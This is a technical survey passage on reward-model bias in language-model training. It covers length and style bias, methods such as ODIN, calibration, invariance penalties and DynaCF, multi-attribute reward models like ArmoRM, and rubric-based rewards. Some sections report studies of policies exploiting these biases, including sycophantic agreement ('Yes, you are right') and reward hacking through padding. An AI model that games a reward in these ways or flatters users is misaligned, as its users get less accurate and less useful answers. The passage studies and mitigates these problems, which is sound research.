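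| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model had the best average score of nearly 40 models but did slightly worse than guessing on Hard comparisons. SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, had the opposite bias and did best when the correct response was the plainer one.

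The Normal column shows the limit of what removing style bias could achieve. If a developer removed the Skywork model's preference for elaborate style and changed nothing else, its Easy and Hard scores would presumably both move toward 75%. The average would rise by only about five points. The model gets a quarter of comparisons wrong even when style is equal, because it does not detect the error in the worse response.

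RM-Bench tests correctness, which is only part of adherence, and its design treats style as irrelevant to every prompt. Its detailed chat responses are about nine times as long as the concise ones, so they contain more information. Some preference for them is reasonable unless their main claim is false.

### A second head that absorbs length

ODIN, the method of Chen and colleagues, tries to separate length from quality while the reward model is learning. In place of the usual single final layer, ODIN has two, a quality head $r_Q$ and a length head $r_L$, which read the same internal representation. Training applies the usual comparison loss to their sum:

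$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_c) + r_L(x,y_c) - r_Q(x,y_r) - r_L(x,y_r)\big).$$

This loss does not determine which head learns what, so a second loss assigns the roles. With $\ell$ for the number of tokens in a response and $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation across a training batch,

$$L_{\text{length}} = |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell).$$

Lowering this loss pushes the quality head's correlation with length toward zero and the length head's toward one. A third loss keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so they use different parts of the representation. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses $r_Q$ as the reward.

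Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on 22,000 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset, starting from the 7-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna. The correlation between reward and length was 0.45 for an ordinary reward model and −0.03 for ODIN. ODIN was only slightly less accurate on test comparisons, at 69.2% compared with 70.1% for the ordinary model.

ODIN's quality head still chose the longer of two responses most of the time. When people preferred the longer response, it agreed with them in 82.4% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary model. When people preferred the shorter one, it agreed in 45.4%, compared with 39.3%. Since people preferred the longer response in about two-thirds of the pairs, these figures imply that the quality head chose the longer response about 73% of the time and the ordinary model about 78%.

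A reward can be uncorrelated with length across a batch of many prompts and still score the longer response higher in most pairs. The comparison loss depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt, so a network could remove the overall correlation by lowering every score for prompts that tend to get long answers. This would not change which response scores higher in any pair. It is unclear whether ODIN did this, but a correlation near zero does not rule it out.

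The policies give better evidence that ODIN helped. Because the GPT-4 judge favors long responses, Chen and colleagues compared policies whose responses had similar average lengths. When that average was about 210 tokens or more, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary model's training runs also used a length penalty and a cap on rewards. Eight students who rated responses to 60 prompts in each comparison also favored the ODIN policies, although their guidelines told them to value brevity.

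The same design works for format. Zhang and colleagues replaced the token count with a count of bold phrases or list items, which cut the reward model's preference for bold text from 89% to 54.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 54%. Bold text is rare, so many batches contained none and the correlation was unstable. To fix this, they grouped pairs by whether they contained the pattern and skipped the extra loss where it was absent. Without this step, removing the bold bias lowered accuracy on RewardBench's Chat category from 98% to 84%. With it, accuracy on Chat and Chat Hard stayed about the same. They had dropped the benchmark's few pairs that differed in format, so this result shows that the method did no harm but could hardly have shown a gain.

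### Subtracting the trend from finished scores

Calibration leaves the reward model as it is and corrects its scores. Huang and colleagues collect many scored responses, estimate the average reward at each length, and subtract the difference in averages from the reward gap. With $\bar r(\ell)$ for the average reward of responses of about length $\ell$, the corrected gap is

$$\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big] - \big[\bar r(\ell_1) - \bar r(\ell_2)\big].$$

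In the earlier example of two answers about the sky, the invented rewards were 3 for the plain answer and 4 for the polished one when the prompt asked for two sentences. Suppose responses as short as the plain answer average 1.5 and responses as long as the polished one average 3.5. The corrected gap is $(3-4)-(1.5-3.5) = 1$, so the plain answer now wins. When the prompt asked for detail, the rewards were 1 and 6, so the corrected gap is $(1-6)-(1.5-3.5) = -3$ and the polished answer still wins.

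The correction fixes both rankings because this hypothetical reward model's scores already depended on the prompt and only overweighted length. Any correction between 1 and 5 would also work. A correction above 5 would rank the plain answer first even when the prompt asks for detail.

Huang and colleagues estimate the averages by fitting a smooth curve through the scores, giving the most weight to nearby lengths and less to outliers. The procedure needs no labels and takes about 30 seconds for 300,000 responses on one processor. It relies on the strong assumption that responses of any two lengths are equally good on average. Where longer responses really are better, calibration also removes some of the reward they deserve. For such cases, the researchers add a constant that sets how much of the curve to subtract.

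Across 33 reward models, calibration raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points on average and cut the average size of the correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character gained 2.2 points, so a crude correction provides much of the benefit. Calibrating for Markdown features instead of length gained 1.9 points.

Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose training pairs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with FsfairX as the reward model. The trained policy won 51.4% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.8% using the original scores and 50% using the fixed penalty. Because this measure adjusts for length, it favors methods that shorten responses. On eight other benchmarks, including IFEval, the policy averaged 62.7% before training, 60.5% after training on the original scores and 61.9% after training on the corrected ones,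 so the correction recovered most of the loss but did not improve on the untrained policy.

### Changing only the surface

ODIN and calibration both rely on correlations in existing responses. Under a stricter definition, a reward is biased by length if changing only a response's length would change its reward. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call a reward counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would never change the reward.

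Training for this directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in length, and the researchers consider such pairs very hard to create. They enforce a consequence of invariance instead. If length has no effect on the reward, then, under their causal assumptions, short and long responses should have the same distribution of rewards. The method sorts responses into $M$ bins by length and adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ to the usual loss:

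$$\lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

$P_m$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two distributions are. A conditional version compares chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones. This allows long responses to receive higher rewards on average if people choose them more often.

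The clearest result concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The researchers built a dataset in which the chosen response began with "Yes, you are right." in 80% of pairs and the rejected one did in the other 20%. They then trained policies and sampled 50 responses per test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 62.6% with the basic penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. On length, policies trained with the penalty did better against the starting model than policies trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty.

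Equal distributions do not guarantee invariance, since two groups of rewards can have the same distribution while individual responses still gain from padding. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, warn that forcing distributions to match may also erase real differences between groups. They object that ODIN's Pearson correlation detects only linear relationships, although Chen and colleagues found that rank correlations with length had vanished too. Li and colleagues propose an alternative, DIR, which trains a helper network to predict a bias attribute, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal representation of both responses. The reward model learns to rank pairs correctly while preventing the helper from predicting the attribute.

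Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do edit responses, but only to decide how much each training pair should count. Fixed rules strip headings and bullets from the chosen response, shorten it, or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. The current reward model then scores the edited versions. If $m$ is the chosen response's original lead over the rejected one and $m_k$ is its lead after edit $k$, the sensitivity of the pair over $K$ edits is

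$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(|m - m_k| + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[m_k < 0]\Big),$$

where the second term adds a penalty $\mu$ whenever an edit reverses the preference. The pair's weight in the loss is $\max(0.1,\, 1-s)$. If removing the headings cuts the lead from 1.0 to 0.7, the pair keeps 70% of its weight. If it cuts the lead from 2.0 to 0.5, the weight falls to the minimum of 10%.

A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50% on Hard comparisons and from 74.4% to 78.2% on Normal ones. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Style is equal in Normal comparisons, so the gain there suggests that the smaller model learned more about substance when training gave less weight to pairs that style could explain.

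Computing the weights only once, before training, reduced Hard accuracy to 38.5%, because an untrained reward model has not yet learned the biases that the edits are meant to expose. Adding the edited responses as extra training pairs also did slightly worse than using them only to set weights.

### Which biases remain in strong reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four were recent and near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often with or without padding.

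They also tried to remove each bias from inside the network. Take the vectors that represent padded answers just before the final layer, and those that represent the concise answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to unit length, gives a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. For any new response with vector $h$, the method deletes the component along that direction:

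$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

If the final layer is linear with weights $w$, the reward falls by $(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. Like calibration, this method subtracts from the reward, but it uses the network's own representation of verbosity instead of a character count.

| Bias | Before removal | Effect of removing a linear direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The DeBERTa model favors padded answers, and several newer models penalize them | Smaller gap between padded and concise answers |
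| Uncertainty | Accuracy falls by 22.6% on average if the correct answer opens with a hedge | Smaller penalty for hedging in all five |
| Position | Results vary by 2% to 28% with the place of the correct option | Less variation in three models |
| Sycophancy | Models accept a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time on questions they otherwise get right | Wrong agreement falls only at the cost of justified agreement or other losses |
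| Model style | Rewards correlate weakly with how typical a response is of particular language models | Too entangled with content for a simple fix, by the researchers' account |

The newer models penalize padding, probably as a side effect of training data that developers had curated against length bias. Lamparth and colleagues study such replacements of one bias with another, which they call bias substitution.

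Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. It also reduced length bias in best-of-n sampling. With 64 responses per prompt, the average absolute correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Huang and colleagues' calibration method did less well on this measure. Fein and colleagues point out that a correction fitted to all prompts together may not work within each one.

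One of their results is hard to explain by a single length bonus. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B penalized padding in mathematics, yet its rewards correlated positively with length (0.27) on RewardBench 2. The longer responses in that benchmark may be better. If they are not, the effect of length on the model's rewards depends on the kind of prompt.

Sycophancy is hard to remove because a response should agree with the user only when the user is right, so no fixed correction works in every case. Length bias was easier to remove partly because the test used school mathematics problems, where padding never helps. When prompts ask for two sentences or a thorough explanation, the value of length depends on the prompt, as the value of agreement does.

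### When the prompt asks for the feature

The main objection to removing length and style in the name of adherence is that people request particular lengths and styles, such as a word limit, a bulleted list or a formal tone. A reward that is fully invariant to length gives a two-sentence answer and a longer version of it the same score, even when the prompt sets a two-sentence limit. DIR would have the same problem if it fully achieved its aim, because a representation with no information about which response is longer cannot support a preference for the shorter one when the prompt calls for it.

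DynaCF can penalize adherence more indirectly. Suppose the prompt asks for a bulleted list and the chosen response supplies one. The rules strip the bullets, a good reward model scores the edited response lower, and DynaCF counts the drop as reliance on a shortcut. It then gives less weight to a pair that teaches the reward model to follow instructions. Before using an edit, Liu, Miao and colleagues check how many words it preserves and, for mathematics and code, whether it keeps all the numbers, but they don't check whether the prompt requested the format.

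Subtracting an average trend is less destructive. In the worked example, the prompt for detail moved the gap by 4 points in favor of the polished answer both before and after the correction. ODIN's loss also allows the quality head to reflect adherence in principle, because a head that favored long answers under some prompts and short ones under others could have no overall correlation with length. Both methods are limited by applying a single correction to every prompt.

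Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this is why removing length bias often lowers a reward model's accuracy. Their answer, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads but does not discard the length head. A third head reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + p(x)\, r_L(x,y).$$

They trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to questions, and compared ALBM with ODIN and with training on length-balanced data. The table gives accuracy and failure rates in percent.

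| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, "length-sensitive" pairs | Failures, "length-neutral" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.2 | 0.51 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| ALBM | 63.2 | −0.02 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

ODIN lost more than four points of accuracy here, compared with about one on OpenAssistant, and ALBM recovered them. But the column names are misleading, because Bu and colleagues sorted pairs by the relative lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by what the prompt asked for. A reward model that restored part of the length bonus for every prompt would also fail less often than ODIN on one group and more often on the other.

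Better evidence that ALBM adapts comes from four categories of questions in the SHP dataset: academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The researchers measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed when they lengthened one response and shortened the other. ALBM's reliance on length followed the human preference for length across categories more closely than ODIN's or the ordinary model's did.

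Policies trained with ALBM also did well against policies trained on the ordinary reward. With GPT-4o as the judge, they won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while policies trained with ODIN won 28% and lost 31%. ALBM's responses were shorter than the ordinary policy's, so a preference for longer responses cannot explain why ALBM did better. ALBM's responses were longer than ODIN's, however, so that preference may explain part of its advantage over ODIN.

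Adapting to the topic of a question is not enough to obey an instruction. The multiplier $p(x)$ can favor longer responses or, if it is negative, shorter ones. But a request for about 200 words needs a reward that rises up to that length and then falls, which one multiplier on a score that tracks length cannot provide. The experiments also do not test explicit length limits, which the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model addresses by putting length requests into the training prompts.

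## The view that the reward should be split into named attributes

ALBM scores length separately and weights that score according to the prompt. A broader proposal does the same for every quality that raters can name. Raters score each response separately on attributes such as correctness, helpfulness and instruction following. A reward model learns to predict each score with a separate final layer, or head, and an explicit formula combines the predictions into one reward. ODIN also uses separate heads, but it trains its two heads on overall comparisons and a token count, without separate attribute ratings.

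A developer who cares about adherence could then read the adherence score directly and give it more weight. This works only if the head named "instruction following" measures adherence rather than being another measure of general quality.

### Datasets with a rating for each attribute

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. The 255,864 responses came from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each attribute, it received a written scale and all four responses to a prompt at once, and it had to give a reason for each score.

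GPT-4 rates instruction following on a scale that covers both the goal of the task and any restrictions, such as a style or format. A response that meets the goal but neglects the restrictions, or the reverse, gets a 3, and one that meets every requirement gets a 5.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use human raters. For the first, *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong et al., 2023), about 200 US contractors rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Correctness means including all the relevant facts without errors, coherence means clear and consistent expression, complexity means intellectual depth, and verbosity means the amount of detail.

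Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, kept the five attributes but put more effort into the labels. They used about 1,000 annotators, had at least three people rate each response, and discarded roughly half of all annotations, which left 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts.

Neither HelpSteer dataset has an attribute for instruction following. If a response exceeded a two-sentence limit, raters might mark it as less helpful or more verbose. But a high verbosity score does not indicate whether the prompt asked for detail.

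### How ArmoRM turns 19 scores into one

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, combined eight rated datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, to build a reward model called ArmoRM. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already worked as an ordinary reward model, and froze its weights. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, this network produces a vector $f(x,y)$. Each of 19 heads computes a score from the vector,

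$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top f(x,y),$$

and training adjusts $w_i$ to bring this score close to the raters' score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. No response has ratings for all 19 attributes, so the loss skips the missing ones. The researchers kept similar attributes from different datasets apart because the raters had followed different guidelines. ArmoRM therefore has two heads for helpfulness, and two for instruction following, one of which covers only code.

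Most of the scores turned out to be "highly correlated with verbosity". The researchers corrected each one by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

$$r_i'(x,y) = r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y).$$

They chose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. For Pearson correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be the covariance of $r_i$ and $r_{\text{verbose}}$ divided by the variance of $r_{\text{verbose}}$. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which has no such formula, so finding $\lambda_i$ requires a numerical search. As with calibration for length, the same correction applies to every prompt.

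The last component, a small network called the gate, reads only the prompt. It outputs a weight $g_i(x)$ for each attribute. The weights cannot be negative and they add up to 1. The reward is the weighted sum

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y).$$

The gate learns its weights from ordinary comparisons with the usual loss while the heads stay fixed. It can learn to emphasize safety for a prompt about weapons and helpfulness for a mathematics problem.

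Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. In an invented example with the two answers to "In two sentences, explain why the sky is blue", only two heads matter. The verbosity scores are 0.2 for the plain answer and 0.9 for the polished one, and $\lambda$ is 0.2 for both heads.

| | Plain, two sentences | Polished, five paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, before and after correction | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.42 |
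| Helpfulness, before and after correction | 0.50 → 0.46 | 0.90 → 0.72 |
| Reward with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Reward with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The plain answer scores higher when the weight on instruction following is above about 0.37. A good gate would set the weight above that level for this prompt and could keep it lower for a prompt with no constraints. But training doesn't require this, because the gate learns from overall preferences, without labels for adherence.

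On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0%, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary reward model it was built on. On Chat Hard, the category with polished responses to the wrong prompt, the score rose from 65.1% to 76.8%. ArmoRM also had more training data and the verbosity correction, so the split alone may not explain the gain. Wang, Xiong and colleagues report accuracy only for the combined reward, so their results don't show how well the instruction-following heads detect a broken instruction.

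The frozen network also limits what the heads can measure. It was trained to predict overall preference, and each head is a linear function of the vector $f(x,y)$ it computes. If $f(x,y)$ does not encode whether a response kept to two sentences, no choice of $w_i$ can recover that information.

### What the ratings measure

Cui and colleagues print an example of GPT-4's ratings for instruction following. A user asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements, and set no constraints. One model replied in two sentences that morning or afternoon is best and that a professional can advise on the dose. GPT-4 gave this answer a 3, partly because it "lacks detail". It gave a longer answer a 4, commenting that the answer could provide more detail, and gave a numbered list of more than 200 words a 5.

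In one UltraFeedback example, generic quality affected the instruction-following score for a short answer about vitamin D, even though GPT-4 was rating that attribute alone and had a definition to work from. The user had not asked for detail. The answer did leave out something useful, that the body absorbs vitamin D best with a meal containing fat, but UltraFeedback rates helpfulness separately. Cui and colleagues present the scores as accurate, and one example can't establish how often generic quality affects them.

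As a statistical check, the table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the HelpSteer datasets. It also gives the agreement between annotators in HelpSteer2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Annotator agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
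| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Verbosity in HelpSteer2 is almost independent of helpfulness, so human raters can keep some attributes apart. Correctness and helpfulness, however, are nearly the same measurement. In the original HelpSteer, correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation), and adding coherence, complexity and verbosity raises this only to 73.0%.

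A high correlation may be legitimate, since a wrong answer really is unhelpful. It may also come from a halo effect, in which one good trait raises a rater's scores for the others. A rough calculation suggests that HelpSteer2 contains some of this. Annotators agreed at about 0.79 on both helpfulness and correctness. Treating that figure as the reliability of one person's rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of three:

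$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92.$$

If rating errors on correctness and helpfulness were independent, the average scores should not correlate above about 0.92, even if every response deserved identical scores on both. The published correlation is 0.94, so annotators who overrated a response on correctness probably tended to overrate it on helpfulness too. The difference is small, though, and filtering the annotations may have contributed to it.

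*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) tested for the effect more directly by having crowdworkers rate reviews and profiles either on one criterion at a time or on all criteria together. Ratings varied less when workers scored the criteria together, which the researchers interpret as a likely halo effect. Each HelpSteer2 annotator also scored all five attributes of a response. Assigning each attribute to a different person might reduce the problem but would cost more.

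*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also reports strong correlations between participants' ratings of fluency, factuality and helpfulness. *FeedEval* (2026) trains three separate networks to score feedback on student essays, one each for specificity, helpfulness and validity. Their scores still correlated at 0.51 to 0.60. Because the networks don't share a representation, the overlap must come from the labels or the feedback itself. Essay feedback is a narrow task, so these figures may not apply to general reward models.

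### Looking inside the network

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the internals of ArmoRM with those of a Skywork reward model that has a single output. Nadaf computed one direction each for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in each network, then measured the cosine between each pair. A cosine of 1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are unrelated. The cosines ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in the Skywork model and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. Some pairs of qualities are therefore further apart in ArmoRM, but at least one pair has almost the same direction.

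Nadaf also listed the ten network components that contributed most to the reward for each quality. The lists for any two qualities had an overlap of 0.82 to 1.00 in the Skywork model and 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM, where 1 means identical lists. This suggests that ArmoRM processes different qualities somewhat differently. However, a component's measured contribution did not predict how much the reward changed when Nadaf swapped its activity between two responses. Nadaf also averaged ArmoRM's 19 heads into one direction, so the analysis did not test the instruction-following heads.

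### Ratings and comparisons on the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether attribute ratings make a better reward model. HelpSteer2's annotators had also compared the two responses to each prompt and said how much better one was, so reward models could be trained on either ratings or comparisons with the same prompts, responses and annotators.

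The ordinary comparison loss ignores the strength of a preference. The researchers added it as a multiplier $m$, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

$$L = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

All the reward models in the table started from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The figures are accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Training | Overall | Chat Hard |
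|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, loss scaled by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Training on ratings worked about as well as training on comparisons once the comparison loss used the strength of preference. Training on five attributes was slightly worse overall than training on helpfulness alone, but slightly better on Chat Hard. The earlier HelpSteer2 paper had argued that learning to predict verbosity would help a reward model distinguish it from quality, but any benefit to accuracy was small.

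The quality of the ratings matters much more than splitting the reward. *HelpSteer2* compares a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the original HelpSteer dataset with one trained on HelpSteer2, which has the same five attributes. Chat Hard accuracy was 59.7% with the original and 80.3% with HelpSteer2. Splitting the reward did little for the model trained on the original dataset, which had noisier labels and example responses from a weaker generator.

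The best result in the table came from combining the two kinds of data, which contain partly different information. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proposes training a comparison head and several attribute heads together on one network. Its theory assumes that the combined attribute scores rise with overall preference. Under that assumption, correlation helps because training on each kind of label improves what the network learns from the other. The gain is in predicting overall preference and does not require the heads to separate adherence from quality.

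### Choosing the weights

The simplest way to combine attribute ratings is to average them. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of UltraFeedback's four attribute ratings and another on a single overall score from GPT-4. The model trained on averages reached 71.0% accuracy across four sets of human comparisons, against 69.9% for the one trained on overall scores. GPT-4 saw four responses side by side when it rated attributes but only one at a time when it gave overall scores, so the advantage may come from the side-by-side format.

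To train policies, the HelpSteer2 researchers used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, because these weights best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, object that searching for weights on a benchmark risks leaking the test data into the method. They also consider learned gates such as ArmoRM's hard to interpret. Their alternative sets each weight from the entropy $H_k$ of an attribute's ratings, which is high when the ratings spread evenly over the scale:

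$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 2.$$

An attribute whose ratings spread evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61. An attribute on which 90% of responses get one score and 10% get another has an entropy of 0.33, and would receive 1.9 times as much weight. The rule is based on the finding that, across ten safety attributes in one dataset, entropy had a correlation of −0.96 with accuracy at predicting people's choices. ENCORE beat equal and random weights on RewardBench's safety tasks.

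Entropy weighting may not work outside safety. An attribute on which every response gets the same score has zero entropy, so it gets the highest weight even though it cannot help choose between two responses. In HelpSteer2, correctness ratings vary much more than coherence ratings, which average 3.64 out of 4, so entropy weighting would probably favor coherence, although correctness predicts helpfulness far better. The supporting theorem does not solve this problem, because it assumes that a high-entropy attribute fails to score correct responses higher, and evenly spread ratings could still be accurate.

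In any weighted sum of attribute scores, enough helpfulness can outweigh a broken instruction. Requiring a minimum score on each attribute prevents this. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) applies such thresholds to UltraFeedback, counting a response as correct only if it scores at least 4 on both helpfulness and instruction following. Thresholds need scores with a fixed meaning, so they work with ratings but not with comparisons, which leave the offset $c(x)$ undetermined. The ratings must also be right. The two-sentence answer about vitamin D, for example, would fail because it was rated 3 for instruction following.

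### What correlated heads still allow

Defenders of named attributes can accept that the heads are correlated and still argue that they are useful. A developer can see which scores produced a reward, notice when verbosity accounts for much of it, and change the weights without retraining the network. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses this flexibility to train policies on mixtures of two ArmoRM scores, then tests them on five, three of which were not used in training. Because ArmoRM also grades the results, the experiments cannot show whether each head measures the attribute it is named after.

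Some simple mathematics supports the defenders. With weights that cannot be negative, reweighting can reverse a ranking only if at least two heads disagree about which response is better. Suppose two heads' reward gaps follow a joint normal distribution centered on zero, with correlation $\rho$. They disagree on a share of pairs equal to

$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}.$$

That is 33% of pairs when the correlation is 0.5 and still 11% when it is 0.94. Those pairs could include many of the cases where adherence and quality conflict, or they could be mostly noise.

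*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) provides evidence that differences between correlated attributes can be real. People's ratings of language models on seven attributes were strongly correlated, and the average of the seven, called common perceived quality, was fairly stable between halves of the raters. After the researchers removed this common part, the remainder still predicted preferences. Participants who said an attribute mattered to them gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people considered strong on it. This relationship disappeared when the researchers paired people's priorities with the wrong attribute.

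That signal came from many people's ratings of whole models. When the researchers replaced those ratings with proxies measured from the text, people's stated priorities no longer predicted which qualities they rewarded. A reward model has a harder task because it must detect the difference in a single response.

Correlation between heads also makes the weights harder to interpret. If two heads give nearly the same score, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the reward, so training cannot determine how to divide the weight between them. ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads may be such a pair. A weight of 0.3 on one of them does not mean this attribute accounts for 30% of the model's preference.

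Inspecting and reweighting heads is most useful when a head tracks adherence even in responses that are otherwise poor. If the instruction-following head scored the polished answer about the sky higher than the plain one, as GPT-4 did with the longer answers about vitamin D, giving that head more weight would worsen the error.

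## The view that each prompt needs its own checklist or rubric

Supporters of checklists want to write down what each prompt requires, then grade the response on each requirement. A fixed attribute has the same definition for every prompt, so UltraFeedback's scale for instruction following can refer to a prompt's requirements but can't list them. The grader has to identify the requirements, check each one and choose one score, in a single judgment that the response's length and polish can sway.

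A checklist for the prompt "In two sentences, explain why the sky is blue" might test whether the response explains the color and whether it has exactly two sentences. A five-paragraph answer fails the second item, however well written it is.

### From criteria to a reward

A language model usually writes the criteria for each prompt before training starts. During training, a judge model or a verifier grades every response on every criterion, and a formula combines the grades. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general form as

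$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the grade on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight.

Let $v_k$ be 1 if the response satisfies criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) defines the two simplest ways to combine these verdicts:

$$\text{all-or-nothing} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k, \qquad \text{fraction satisfied} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k.$$

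Suppose the prompt is "In two sentences, explain to a child why the sky is blue, without the word 'scatter'." A policy might write these four responses:

| Response | Explains the color | Two sentences | Suits a child | Avoids the word | All-or-nothing | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, five paragraphs | yes | no | yes | yes | 0 | 0.75 |
| Technical, two sentences | yes | yes | no | yes | 0 | 0.75 |
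| "Blue is a lovely color. The sky wears it every day." | no | yes | yes | yes | 0 | 0.75 |
| Technical, five paragraphs | yes | no | no | yes | 0 | 0.50 |

Much of this work trains policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Responses with a positive result become more likely. Under all-or-nothing scoring, every result here is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Under fraction-satisfied scoring, the first three responses get +0.58 and the last gets −1.73, so the response that explains nothing is reinforced as much as the two that answer the question. *Rubrics to Tokens* calls these problems reward sparsity and reward ambiguity.

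Weighting the items can reduce the ambiguity. If the first item counts double, the first two responses score 0.8 and the evasive one scores 0.6. But someone still has to choose the weights, and the first two responses remain tied.

How sparse an all-or-nothing reward is depends on whether violations cluster in the same responses. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with about 7.6 expert-written criteria per prompt. *Rubrics to Tokens* reports that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters satisfied 79% of these criteria. If violations were independent, roughly 17% of the model's responses would satisfy every criterion, but 44% did. Complete passes are fairly common on average, but a group of responses to a hard prompt may still contain none.

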